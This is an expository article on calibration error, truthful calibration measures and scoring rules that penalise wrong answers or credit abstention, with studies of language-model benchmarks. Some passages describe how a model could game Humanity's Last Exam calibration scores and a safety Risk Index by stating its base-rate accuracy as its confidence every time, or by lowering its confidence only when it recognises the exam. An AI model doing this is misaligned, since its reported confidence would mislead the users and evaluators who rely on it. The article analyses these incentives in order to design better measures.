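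Certain events make misreporting easy, but the incentive doesn't depend on them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for any series of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows at least in proportion to √T, while some other strategy keeps the total down to a power of log T. Both errors shrink towards zero per forecast as the series gets longer, so the incentive matters mainly for comparing forecasters who are already close to calibrated. The strategy also requires seeing earlier outcomes before making later forecasts, which a forecasting system may be able to do but a model answering a fixed list of benchmark questions usually can't.

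### How bins change the ranking

Binning reduces the noise in honest reports, because each bin averages over several events. But it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider n events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With m bins, each bin holds about n/m honest forecasts, and the honest error is of the order of √(m/n). A constant report uses only one bin, so its error is of the order of 1/√n. For 1,000 events, the expected errors are roughly as follows:

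| Number of bins | Honest reports | Constant 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

A forecaster can therefore lower its error by reporting less precisely. Suppose it reports 0.25 for every event with a probability below 0.5 and 0.75 for every other event. These reports are calibrated and occupy only two bins, so with 100 bins the expected error falls from 0.10 to about 0.015. But users can no longer tell a 55% chance from a 95% one. Using fewer bins weakens this incentive but also hides real miscalibration, because more errors cancel within each bin.

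The number of bins can also reverse a comparison between models. Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and applied temperature scaling to checkpoints saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's standard binned calibration error against its classification error. For one small architecture, the trend flipped between 5 and 2,000 bins, so with the same predictions, more accurate checkpoints appeared better calibrated at one bin count and worse calibrated at the other. Nixon and colleagues had seen such reversals in 2019, as had Minderer and colleagues in 2021.

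One likely reason is that the two settings measure different things. The test set had 5,000 images, so 2,000 bins hold an average of 2.5 images each. This moves the result toward absolute error, which favours accurate, confident classifiers. With five bins, the average is 1,000 images per bin, and the result mostly reflects whether confidence is too high or too low over a wide range. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversals to the measure's lack of truthfulness, and found stable rankings with measures they had built to be truthful. Their theory assumes that the models are already nearly calibrated, and they warn that this may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

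### What a language model would learn to report

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI. Models answer each question and state their confidence, and another model marks the answers. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks models by accuracy, but it also lists their calibration errors and describes calibration as an important metric. This error is a variant of binned ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps across bins, which gives more weight to large gaps.

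In late November 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 percentage points. Two models with accuracies of about 46.5% had calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. These numbers don't show which of the two was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model optimized on accuracy and calibration error would learn to answer as well as it could and always state its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the top model stated 55% for all 2,500 questions, its calibration error would fall from 39 to a few points of random noise, and its accuracy would not change. This might not take training, since a developer could put the number in the model's instructions. The model's confidence would no longer help users decide which answers to check, but the model would still fit Scale Labs' description of good calibration, in which average confidence is similar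 to accuracy.

The model would also gain little by learning which questions it was more likely to get right, because more informative confidences would not noticeably lower its calibration error on a long exam.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on the exam than earlier models, and Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, asked whether they were really better calibrated. The drop could mean that these models were better at recognizing their mistakes, but it could also come from lower confidence across the board. Models tend to be far too confident on this exam, so one that stated less confidence on every question would usually reduce its error without getting any better at identifying its wrong answers.

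The choice of questions may add to the incentive. Scale Labs accepted exact-answer questions for human review only if several leading models answered them incorrectly. A newer model that shares some of those models' weaknesses will do worse on the exam than on other questions that look equally hard. Confidence that was well calibrated for ordinary questions would then be too high on the exam. A model that recognized the exam could improve its score by lowering its confidence only there.

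A high calibration error is still informative. Many of the weaker models on the leaderboard have accuracies below 10% and errors of around 80, so they stated high confidence in mostly wrong answers. A low error is more ambiguous, because a model can achieve it either by assigning high confidence to its right answers and low confidence to its wrong ones, or by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Sampling noise is a minor issue with 2,500 questions and errors this large. The main problem is that calibration error gives no credit for confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

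The metric is also used in a safety ranking. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, one of which is miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer could therefore improve the safety ranking of a model with high calibration error by making the model state the same confidence every time.

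## Calibration measures built to be truthful

ECE rewards misreporting because a forecaster can reduce the sampling noise in its score by pooling its reports. Researchers have since built measures that remove or nearly remove this incentive. When the forecaster makes every report before seeing any outcome, a calibration measure can be exactly truthful, although a better-informed forecaster then scores only slightly better. When outcomes arrive between reports, exact truthfulness is impossible, but the gain from misreporting can be extremely small.

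### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

A calibration measure is complete if the expected error of every calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows. It is sound if the expected error of every miscalibrated forecaster does not. Truthfulness, as before, means that reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible expected error. Here is how several measures do when all reports precede all outcomes:

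| Measure | Complete? | Sound? | Truthful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, whatever happens | yes | no | yes |
| Brier score | no | yes | yes |
| Exact ECE | no | yes | no |
| Binned ECE, with slowly growing number of bins | yes | yes | no |
| Smooth calibration error | yes | yes | approximately |
| Averaged two-bin error | yes | yes | yes |

The Brier score is trivially sound, because only a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores zero. It is not complete, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average of r(1 − r), no matter how many forecasts there are. In the earlier series of 0.2 and 0.8 events, the overconfident forecaster's score lies between those of the two calibrated forecasters, so one cannot tell from a Brier score alone whether a forecaster is calibrated.

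Exact ECE is incomplete because a calibrated forecaster who never repeats a report keeps a large error forever. Haghtalab and colleagues, who introduced truthfulness as a requirement for calibration measures, use a weaker version of completeness that mainly tests constant reports. Exact ECE satisfies this weaker version.

### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues built the first calibration measure that meets all three demands. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. To compute it for T forecasts:

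1. Draw a cut point q at random between 0 and 1.
2. Put the reports below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. In each bin, add up report minus outcome, and square the total.
4. Add the two squares and divide by T².
5. Average the result over all possible values of q.

For the ten forecasts in the ECE example, report minus outcome sums to 0.6 across the three reports of 0.2, −0.2 across the two reports of 0.4, −0.6 across the two of 0.7, and −0.3 across the three of 0.9.

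| Cut point | Probability of such a cut | Total below the cut | Total above the cut | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 1.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The sums of squares average 0.706, and dividing by 10² gives an ATB of 0.0071. Sampling cut points is unnecessary because the totals change only where the cut passes a report.

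With a single bin, the overconfident forecaster would look calibrated because the errors in its reports of 0 and of 1 would cancel. Any cut between 0 and 1 puts those reports in separate bins, so their errors can't cancel. A fixed cut would still miss errors that cancel on the same side of it, but a miscalibrated forecaster's errors can't cancel at every cut. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB is at least 2/9 of the squared smooth calibration error and at most six times the smooth calibration error. The two measures therefore shrink to zero together, which makes ATB complete and sound.

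### Why no misreport lowers it

Consider one bin, and let r, p and x be the report, true probability and outcome of each forecast in it. The bin's total error has two parts:

sum of (r − x) = sum of (r − p) + sum of (p − x).

The sum of (r − p) is the bias, which depends on the forecaster. The sum of (p − x) is luck, which averages zero. If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, and the expected square of the total is

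(sum of (r − p))² + sum of p(1 − p).

Now add the two bins. Each forecast is in exactly one of them, so the variances always add up to the same number, wherever the cut falls and whatever the forecaster reports. Averaging over cuts gives

expected ATB = average of (bias below² + bias above²) / T² + (sum of all p(1 − p)) / T².

Honest reports make every bias zero, and no report can change the variance part. This proves that ATB is truthful.

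The same argument works for any binning method that does not use the outcomes, as long as the formula does not divide by bin size. A squared version of ordinary binned ECE does divide by bin size, which makes the luck part roughly proportional to the number of occupied bins. A forecaster can therefore cut that part to about a tenth by moving all its reports from ten bins into one. Hartline and colleagues show that equal-sized bins solve this problem. The evaluator sorts the reports, breaks ties at random and puts the same number in each bin, for example 100 in each of ten bins for 1,000 forecasts. The forecaster can no longer affect the bin sizes, so the squared error is truthful even with the division.

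### How little it rewards knowledge

ATB removes the advantage of the base-rate strategy, but only just. Suppose an evaluator draws T cases independently, with true probabilities p that average μ. A forecaster who always reports μ has all its reports in one bin at every cut. Its bias is the sum of (μ − p), and the expected square of that sum, divided by T², is Var(p)/T. An honest forecaster has no bias, and the variance part is the same for both. The honest forecaster's expected advantage is therefore

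Var(p) / T under ATB, and Var(p) under the Brier score.

If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, Var(p) is about 0.009. With 1,000 cases, knowing every true probability improves the expected Brier score by 0.009 and the expected ATB by 0.000009.

Even this advantage comes only from random variation in which cases are drawn. If the constant forecaster knew the exact average of the true probabilities in the sample, its bias would be zero and its expected ATB would equal the honest forecaster's. ATB is strictly truthful only for a forecaster that must choose its reporting rule before the evaluator draws the cases.

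On 1,000 cases, the difference between the two forecasters' ATB typically varies by about 0.0001 from sample to sample, more than ten times the honest forecaster's expected advantage. More cases don't help, because the advantage and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/T. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster's expected advantage on 1,000 cases is about three times its standard error, and that ratio grows with more cases.

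The four forecasters from the series of 0.2 and 0.8 events show what ATB does measure well. These are expected values for 1,000 events, each equally likely to be of either kind:

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score | ATB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | yes | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Informed | yes | 0.16 | 0.00016 |
| Overconfident | no | 0.20 | 0.0202 |
| Random | no | 0.34 | 0.0273 |

Expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by T when the forecaster is calibrated, but when the forecaster is miscalibrated, a bias that does not shrink as T grows dominates ATB. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB can detect a smooth calibration error of order 1/√T, and that no measure can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

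ATB has much the same weakness as ECE when used to choose between models. The overconfident forecaster's ATB is about 80 times the constant forecaster's, although its users pay 250 and the constant forecaster's users pay 300 when the precaution costs 3. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, suppose a forecaster knows every probability but reports each one a percentage point too high. This adds at least 0.00005 to its ATB, more than five times the entire benefit it gets under ATB from knowing the probabilities. Truthfulness guarantees only that no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. A real model doesn't know these, so it may still score better by using the base-rate strategy, as it may under ECE.

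Training on ATB could also leave a model stuck at the base rate. Suppose outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. Reporting 0.5 every time is calibrated, and so is predicting every outcome perfectly. Reports of 0.25 and 0.75, halfway between the two, are badly miscalibrated, so a sound measure has to give them a high error. ATB is 0 for the constant reports, about 0.016 for the halfway reports and 0 for the perfect ones, so it rises before it falls as a model moves gradually from the base rate to perfect predictions. Hartline and colleagues describe this conflict, which may explain why nobody had found a truthful calibration measure earlier.

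The same thing happens with uncertain events. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, if a model that always reports 0.5 moves each report a third of the way to the true probability, its expected ATB on 1,000 cases rises by about 0.00009. That is roughly nine times as much as it would fall if the reports moved all the way. The expected Brier score improves with every move toward the true probabilities. An evaluator who wants to use ATB in training can add the Brier score to it. True probabilities minimize both expected scores, so they also minimize the sum, and the Brier score adds the reward for knowledge that ATB lacks.

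### Sequential forecasts and random subsamples

The proof for ATB fails when a forecaster sees outcomes between reports, because it can then choose bins for its later reports based on earlier outcomes. In the three-block example, with 56 heads in 100 tosses, the honest forecaster's ATB is 0.0004 and the strategic forecaster's is 0.

Haghtalab and colleagues weaken this strategy with the subsampled smooth calibration error. The evaluator flips a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, computes the smooth calibration error on the forecasts that do, and averages this error over all possible coin flips. A forecaster can still cancel its earlier bad luck over the whole series, but it can't cancel it in every random subset.

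In the three-block example, only the reports of 0.5 produce error. Their total error in a random subset has a standard deviation of about 3.5 for the honest forecaster and 2.6 for the strategic one, so misreporting now removes about a quarter of the error instead of all of it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of events, misreporting can reduce the expected error by at most a constant factor, which does not depend on T.

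### Guarantees for people who act on forecasts

Another approach is to measure miscalibration by the harm it does to users. U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user could have, given limits on the size of their gains and losses. A user's regret is how much worse they do by following the forecasts than by acting on the best single probability throughout. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a measure decision-theoretic if it is always at least some fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, so a low value means low regret for every user.

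For any one user, honest forecasts minimize expected regret. But the largest regret across users is that of the unluckiest user, and a forecaster can reduce it by exaggerating its uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao show this with equal numbers of events whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If slightly more than 20% of the 0.2 events happen, a user who would take a precaution at 21% regrets trusting the honest report, and the total regret is typically on the order of √T. If the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the observed frequencies almost never come close enough to those numbers to cause regret, so the expected error is exponentially small.

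These hedged reports still harm users. In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 3, a user should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.3. Both 0.4 and 0.6 exceed it, so the user pays for the precaution every time and loses the savings that honest reports would bring. U-calibration error doesn't include this loss, because a user who relied on the base rate would have paid just as much. Subsampling doesn't remove the incentive to hedge.

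Another problem with decision-theoretic measures is that a tiny change in a forecast can change what a user does. Qiao and Zhao construct a series in which the first event has a probability of 0.5. The next probability is slightly higher after each event that happens and slightly lower after each one that doesn't, and each step is half the size of the previous one. The probabilities approach a final value. Every event with a probability below that value happened, since all the probabilities after it were higher, and every event with a probability above that value did not happen.

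A user whose cutoff is the final value therefore chooses wrongly every time by following the true probabilities, so the honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to T. Under U-calibration, always reporting 0.5 keeps the total error to about √T. Qiao and Zhao prove that every complete, decision-theoretic measure has a similar gap, with honest reports getting an error proportional to T and constant reports getting a much smaller one.

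The construction needs extremely precise probabilities. After 50 events, the steps are more than 500 trillion times smaller than the first. Qiao and Zhao therefore also study probabilities with some random noise, and propose a measure called subsampled step calibration error. Like ATB, it divides the reports at a cut, but it chooses the cut that maximizes the total error of the reports up to it. It counts the bias itself, so reporting 0.4 for events with probability 0.2 produces a large error. For independent events with fixed probabilities, the honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the minimum. With noise of size c, the factor grows only with the square root of log(1/c), apart from a small additive term. The measure also remains decision-theoretic.

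### The impossibility of exact truthfulness

These results left open whether any sequential measure could be complete, sound and exactly truthful. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that none can be, even when all the events are independent. They report that Dewasurendra independently proved related results the same year.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts. A forecaster knows that 50 fair coin tosses will be followed by 50 events that are certain to happen. The probability that every toss comes up 0 is 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. If that happens, an honest forecaster will have reported 0.5 for each toss and will then report 1 for each certain event. Its record will look badly miscalibrated because none of the events it gave a 50% chance happened.

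A strategic forecaster reports honestly unless all the tosses come up 0, in which case it keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events. Exactly half of the 100 events to which it assigned 0.5 then happen, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. When the series is long enough, a complete and sound measure must give this record a lower error than the honest forecaster's. The strategic forecaster does better in one extremely rare case and equally well in all others, so its expected error is lower.

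For measures that depend on order, Gokul and colleagues compare two random records. In the calibrated record, every report is 0.5 and half of the events happen. In the miscalibrated one, the forecaster reports 1 for every event that happens and 0.5 for every event that doesn't. Gokul and colleagues turn the first record into the second by replacing one forecast at a time. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so at least one replacement must raise it. That replacement changes the report only if the event happens, from 0.5 to 1. So after some history, a forecaster who knows that the next event will happen does better to report 0.5. Gokul and colleagues then construct a series of independent events in which this history can occur.

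A related result shows why the Brier score has to be incomplete. Suppose a measure is exactly truthful for all sequences, including those with dependent events. If events have a probability of 0.75, the expected error for honestly reporting 0.75 must be at least a third of the expected error for reporting 0.5. The honest error therefore can't vanish unless the error for reporting 0.5, a clear misreport, vanishes too.

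### How small the remaining incentive can be

The proof guarantees only a minuscule gain from misreporting. With the fair-coin records and T = 100, it is at least about 3 × 10⁻³² of the difference in expected error between the two records. Gokul and colleagues also show that the actual incentive can be very small, by modifying an existing measure in two steps:

1. Compute the smooth calibration error and subtract an allowance for sampling noise, T to the power −α, where α is between 0 and 1/2. If the result is negative, use zero.
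2. Add the Brier score, multiplied by the same small number.

An honest forecaster's calibration error almost always falls within the allowance, so it has almost nothing to gain by correcting for bad luck. The Brier score adds a penalty for every misreport. Once the number of forecasts, T, is large enough, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest achievable error. With α = 1/4 and a million forecasts, this factor is about 1.0000002.

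The allowance makes the measure less sensitive. With α = 1/4, the allowance is about 0.03 for a million forecasts and 0.1 for 10,000. A forecaster who reports 0.6 for 10,000 fair coin tosses would therefore get almost no calibration penalty, and almost all of its score would come from the Brier part. For forecasters who are close to calibrated, the measure is essentially a scaled-down Brier score, so it rewards knowledge more than ATB does. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster's expected advantage over the base rate on 1,000 forecasts is about 0.0016, compared with 0.000009 under ATB.

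### Choosing among many answers

All the measures so far assume that the evaluator chooses the events. But evaluators usually score a classifier with many possible answers only on its confidence in its top answer. Lu and colleagues show that applying a truthful binary measure to these confidences does not give a truthful measure, because a model can change which event is scored by changing its top answer.

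Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with three options, A, B and C. On half the questions, A is correct with probability 2/3, and B and C with probability 1/6 each. On the other half, A is never correct, and B and C are each correct with probability 1/2. An honest model's top answer is therefore correct with probability 2/3 or 1/2, depending on the question. Its bias is zero, so its expected ATB, about 0.00024, comes entirely from the variances q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the top answer is correct.

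A dishonest model gives each option a probability of 1/3 on every question, and the evaluator breaks the tie in favour of A. The model's confidence is always 1/3, and A is correct on a third of the questions, so its bias is also zero. But half of its answers are certain to be wrong and therefore have no variance, so its expected ATB is about 0.00011. This is less than half the honest model's, although the dishonest model's accuracy is 33%, compared with 58% for the honest model.

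Lu and colleagues fix this by adding to the error the share of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, n. Each question's contribution to an unbiased model's expected error changes from q(1 − q)/n² to [q(1 − q) + (1 − q)]/n² = (1 − q²)/n². This falls as q rises, so the model minimizes its expected error by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In the example, the corrected error is about 0.00065 for the honest model and 0.00078 for the dishonest one. The correction is at most 1/n, so the measure remains complete and sound.

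Their other solution is to treat the probability of each option as a separate yes-or-no forecast, compute a truthful binary error for each option and average the results. This method needs no correction because the model's choice of answer does not affect which events count.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if two models are calibrated and every user would do at least as well with the first model's forecasts as with the second's, a truthful measure gives the first model an expected error no higher than the second's. To test this on image classifiers, they scored the models with several proper rules and kept the largest set of models that all the rules ranked in the same order. Both of their truthful error measures closely followed that order.

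This agreement is less independent than it may seem, because Lu and colleagues had used temperature scaling to bring the classifiers close to calibration. For a calibrated model, n times the expected truthful error equals the expected penalty under a proper rule. For a miscalibrated model, the same quantity also includes a bias that grows with n. For example, suppose the corrected error is computed with ten equal-sized bins on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Confidence that is 20 points too high on every question would add 10 to n times the error, while differences in knowledge between calibrated models could change it by at most 1.

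## Penalties for errors and credit for abstaining

Most benchmarks for language models record an answer but no probability, and they usually score accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Because abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, guessing can raise an unsure model's score but can't lower it. Evaluators can remove this incentive by deducting points for wrong answers or giving partial credit for abstaining. Either the penalty or the credit can be set so that the best strategy is to answer exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds a chosen threshold. Language models often don't follow this strategy, though, especially when the scoring rule is given only in a prompt.

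### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being correct. When the metric is accuracy, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer also scores 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever p is above 0. On an exam with four options per question, a model with no knowledge of the subject gets about 25% by guessing and 0% by abstaining.

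*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never optimal under such a score, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. At least one answer would earn the point, so some answer must have a positive chance of earning it under the model's beliefs, while abstaining has none.

Their paper includes a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions:

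| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 points |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 points |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini came first, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered almost everything it had skipped before, but judging by the change in its totals, only about 9% of those extra answers were correct. Its abstentions had mostly prevented wrong answers, but they had also lowered its accuracy enough to put it behind o4-mini.

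### The threshold penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that answers with probability p of being correct expects

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a threshold t, the evaluator sets L = t/(1 − t):

| Threshold t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
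| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 99 |

Accuracy is the case t = 0. On an exam with four options per question, a penalty of 1/3 for each wrong answer puts the threshold at 0.25, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

The evaluator can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Multiplying every penalty score by 1 − t and adding t gives these numbers, so the two versions rank models in the same order.

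For example, suppose t = 0.75 and a model has a belief of 0.7 that its answer is right. With the penalty of 3, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, and abstaining earns 0. With credit for abstaining, answering earns 0.7 on average, and abstaining earns 0.75. The model should abstain in both cases, even though its answer is probably right. With a belief of 0.8, it should answer, which earns an average of 0.2 with the penalty and 0.8 with the credit.

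C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1970 for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Researchers still call t Chow's threshold.

In terms of Healy's menu of bets, this score offers only two: a sure payment of t, or a payment of 1 if the answer is correct. The best expected payment is t for beliefs up to t and p for beliefs above it. On a graph, that is two straight lines with a single bend at t, so a model's choice reveals only whether its belief exceeds t. At t = 0.75, models with beliefs of 0.76 and 0.99 should both answer, and models with beliefs of 0.74 and 0.01 should both abstain. The score is incentive-compatible for this decision, and also for choosing the likeliest answer, but for nothing finer. (Averaging it over many thresholds can produce a strictly proper rule.)

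A wrong decision about whether to answer loses little when p is near the threshold. In the credit version, the average loss is the distance between p and t, so a model that answers with a belief of 0.7 when t is 0.75 loses only 0.05 on average. A model that believes 0.8 when its true chance is 0.5 also answers, and loses 0.25. A reader can't tell from the score whether such a model misjudged its chances or ignored the threshold.

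### When abstaining earns too much

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that abstains on everything never hallucinates but is useless, and a badly chosen score can make abstaining on everything the best policy.

If a correct answer earns R, a wrong answer costs β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays only when

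p > (γ + β)/(R + β).

Once γ is as large as R, the right-hand side is at least 1, so even a model that is certain gains nothing by answering. But total abstention can be optimal with much less credit. If a model's beliefs on a set of hard questions run from 0.2 to 0.7, its best policy at t = 0.75 is to answer none of them. That may be what a user with high stakes wants. But it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to compare models, because every model with no belief above 0.75 should get the same score, even if some would answer more accurately than others.

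In the credit version, a program that always replies "I don't know" scores 0.75 at this threshold, which could look impressive next to ordinary accuracies. In the penalty version it scores 0, so a negative score shows that a model would have done better by never answering.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A reply with factual errors can count as fair and get 5 or 6 points, while one that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, so an "I don't know" may still score below a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized hallucination benchmarks cannot outweigh all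 the others, so evaluators should change the main benchmarks.

Choosing the penalty is difficult because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing an elevator's weight limit, for example, does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of t = 0.75, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For t = 0, it tells the model to make its best guess. A cautious model can then guess when appropriate, without scoring lower than a model that always guesses.

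To see which scores would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple mitigation on four frontier models in February 2026. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. These were the average scores over all 4,326 questions:

| Model | Unstated rule, no penalty (accuracy) | Unstated rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
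| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

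When the rule was not stated, the difference between the first two scores was the share of wrong answers. The mitigation cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the mitigation raised every score.

Two features of the table weaken it as evidence for stating the rule. A penalty of 1 favours the mitigation even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. And in the stated condition without a penalty, where the model must always answer, Kalai and colleagues replaced the mitigation with a version that picks the better of the two answers, so the gain in that column comes from a different procedure. Stating the rule did clearly change how the unmitigated models behaved. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to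 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the mitigation, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct.

Kalai and colleagues have their own reservations. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use and could test whether a model can judge for itself how much an error matters. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for an answer like "I would guess 1912". The experiment is not a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used default settings and did not equalize costs.

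Evaluators can also apply a penalty without announcing it, to measure how products behave as sold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty of 4 to three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. Google's system was the most accurate, at 96.8% to OpenAI's 94.8%, but OpenAI's had the better penalized score, 0.86 to 0.79. Part of that gap comes from an extra rule that counted any answer as wrong if the documents did not contain it. By the paper's figures, OpenAI's system would still lead by about 0.02 without that rule. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last of the three on both measures.

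### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model doesn't receive the points described in a prompt, so any effect they have on its behaviour has to come from its earlier training. Kalai and colleagues found some effect, but a model can abstain more often just because the prompt mentions abstaining, without comparing any probability with the threshold.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these two explanations. Moon tested 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording at several thresholds. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These were the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

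| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though the rule rewards abstaining more at higher thresholds.

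Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. It is harder to rule out that the models followed the rule but gave almost every answer a probability below 0.5 of being correct, which would justify abstaining at all three thresholds. Those estimates would have been much too low, however, since probabilities that Moon derived from the models' own judgments justified answering 46% of the questions at t = 0.5.

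The results without the line are more clearly inconsistent with the rule. A model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule never declines a question at one threshold and then answers it at a higher one. On average, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. Moon notes that random variation could cause some of these reversals, and that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs.

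Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described the choice abstractly and contained no question. Small changes in wording also affected abstention. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, 10% and 35% with two paraphrases, and 55% when it mentioned no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

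*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature paper, seems to get the arithmetic of its own rule wrong. According to Moon, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), it paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile from 67%, so a model with a belief of 0.7 would expect a better score from answering even though it was below the stated threshold.

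Larger models can also fail to respond to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models about penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more, but the prompt also stated explicitly when to abstain, and the questions were about obscure facts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

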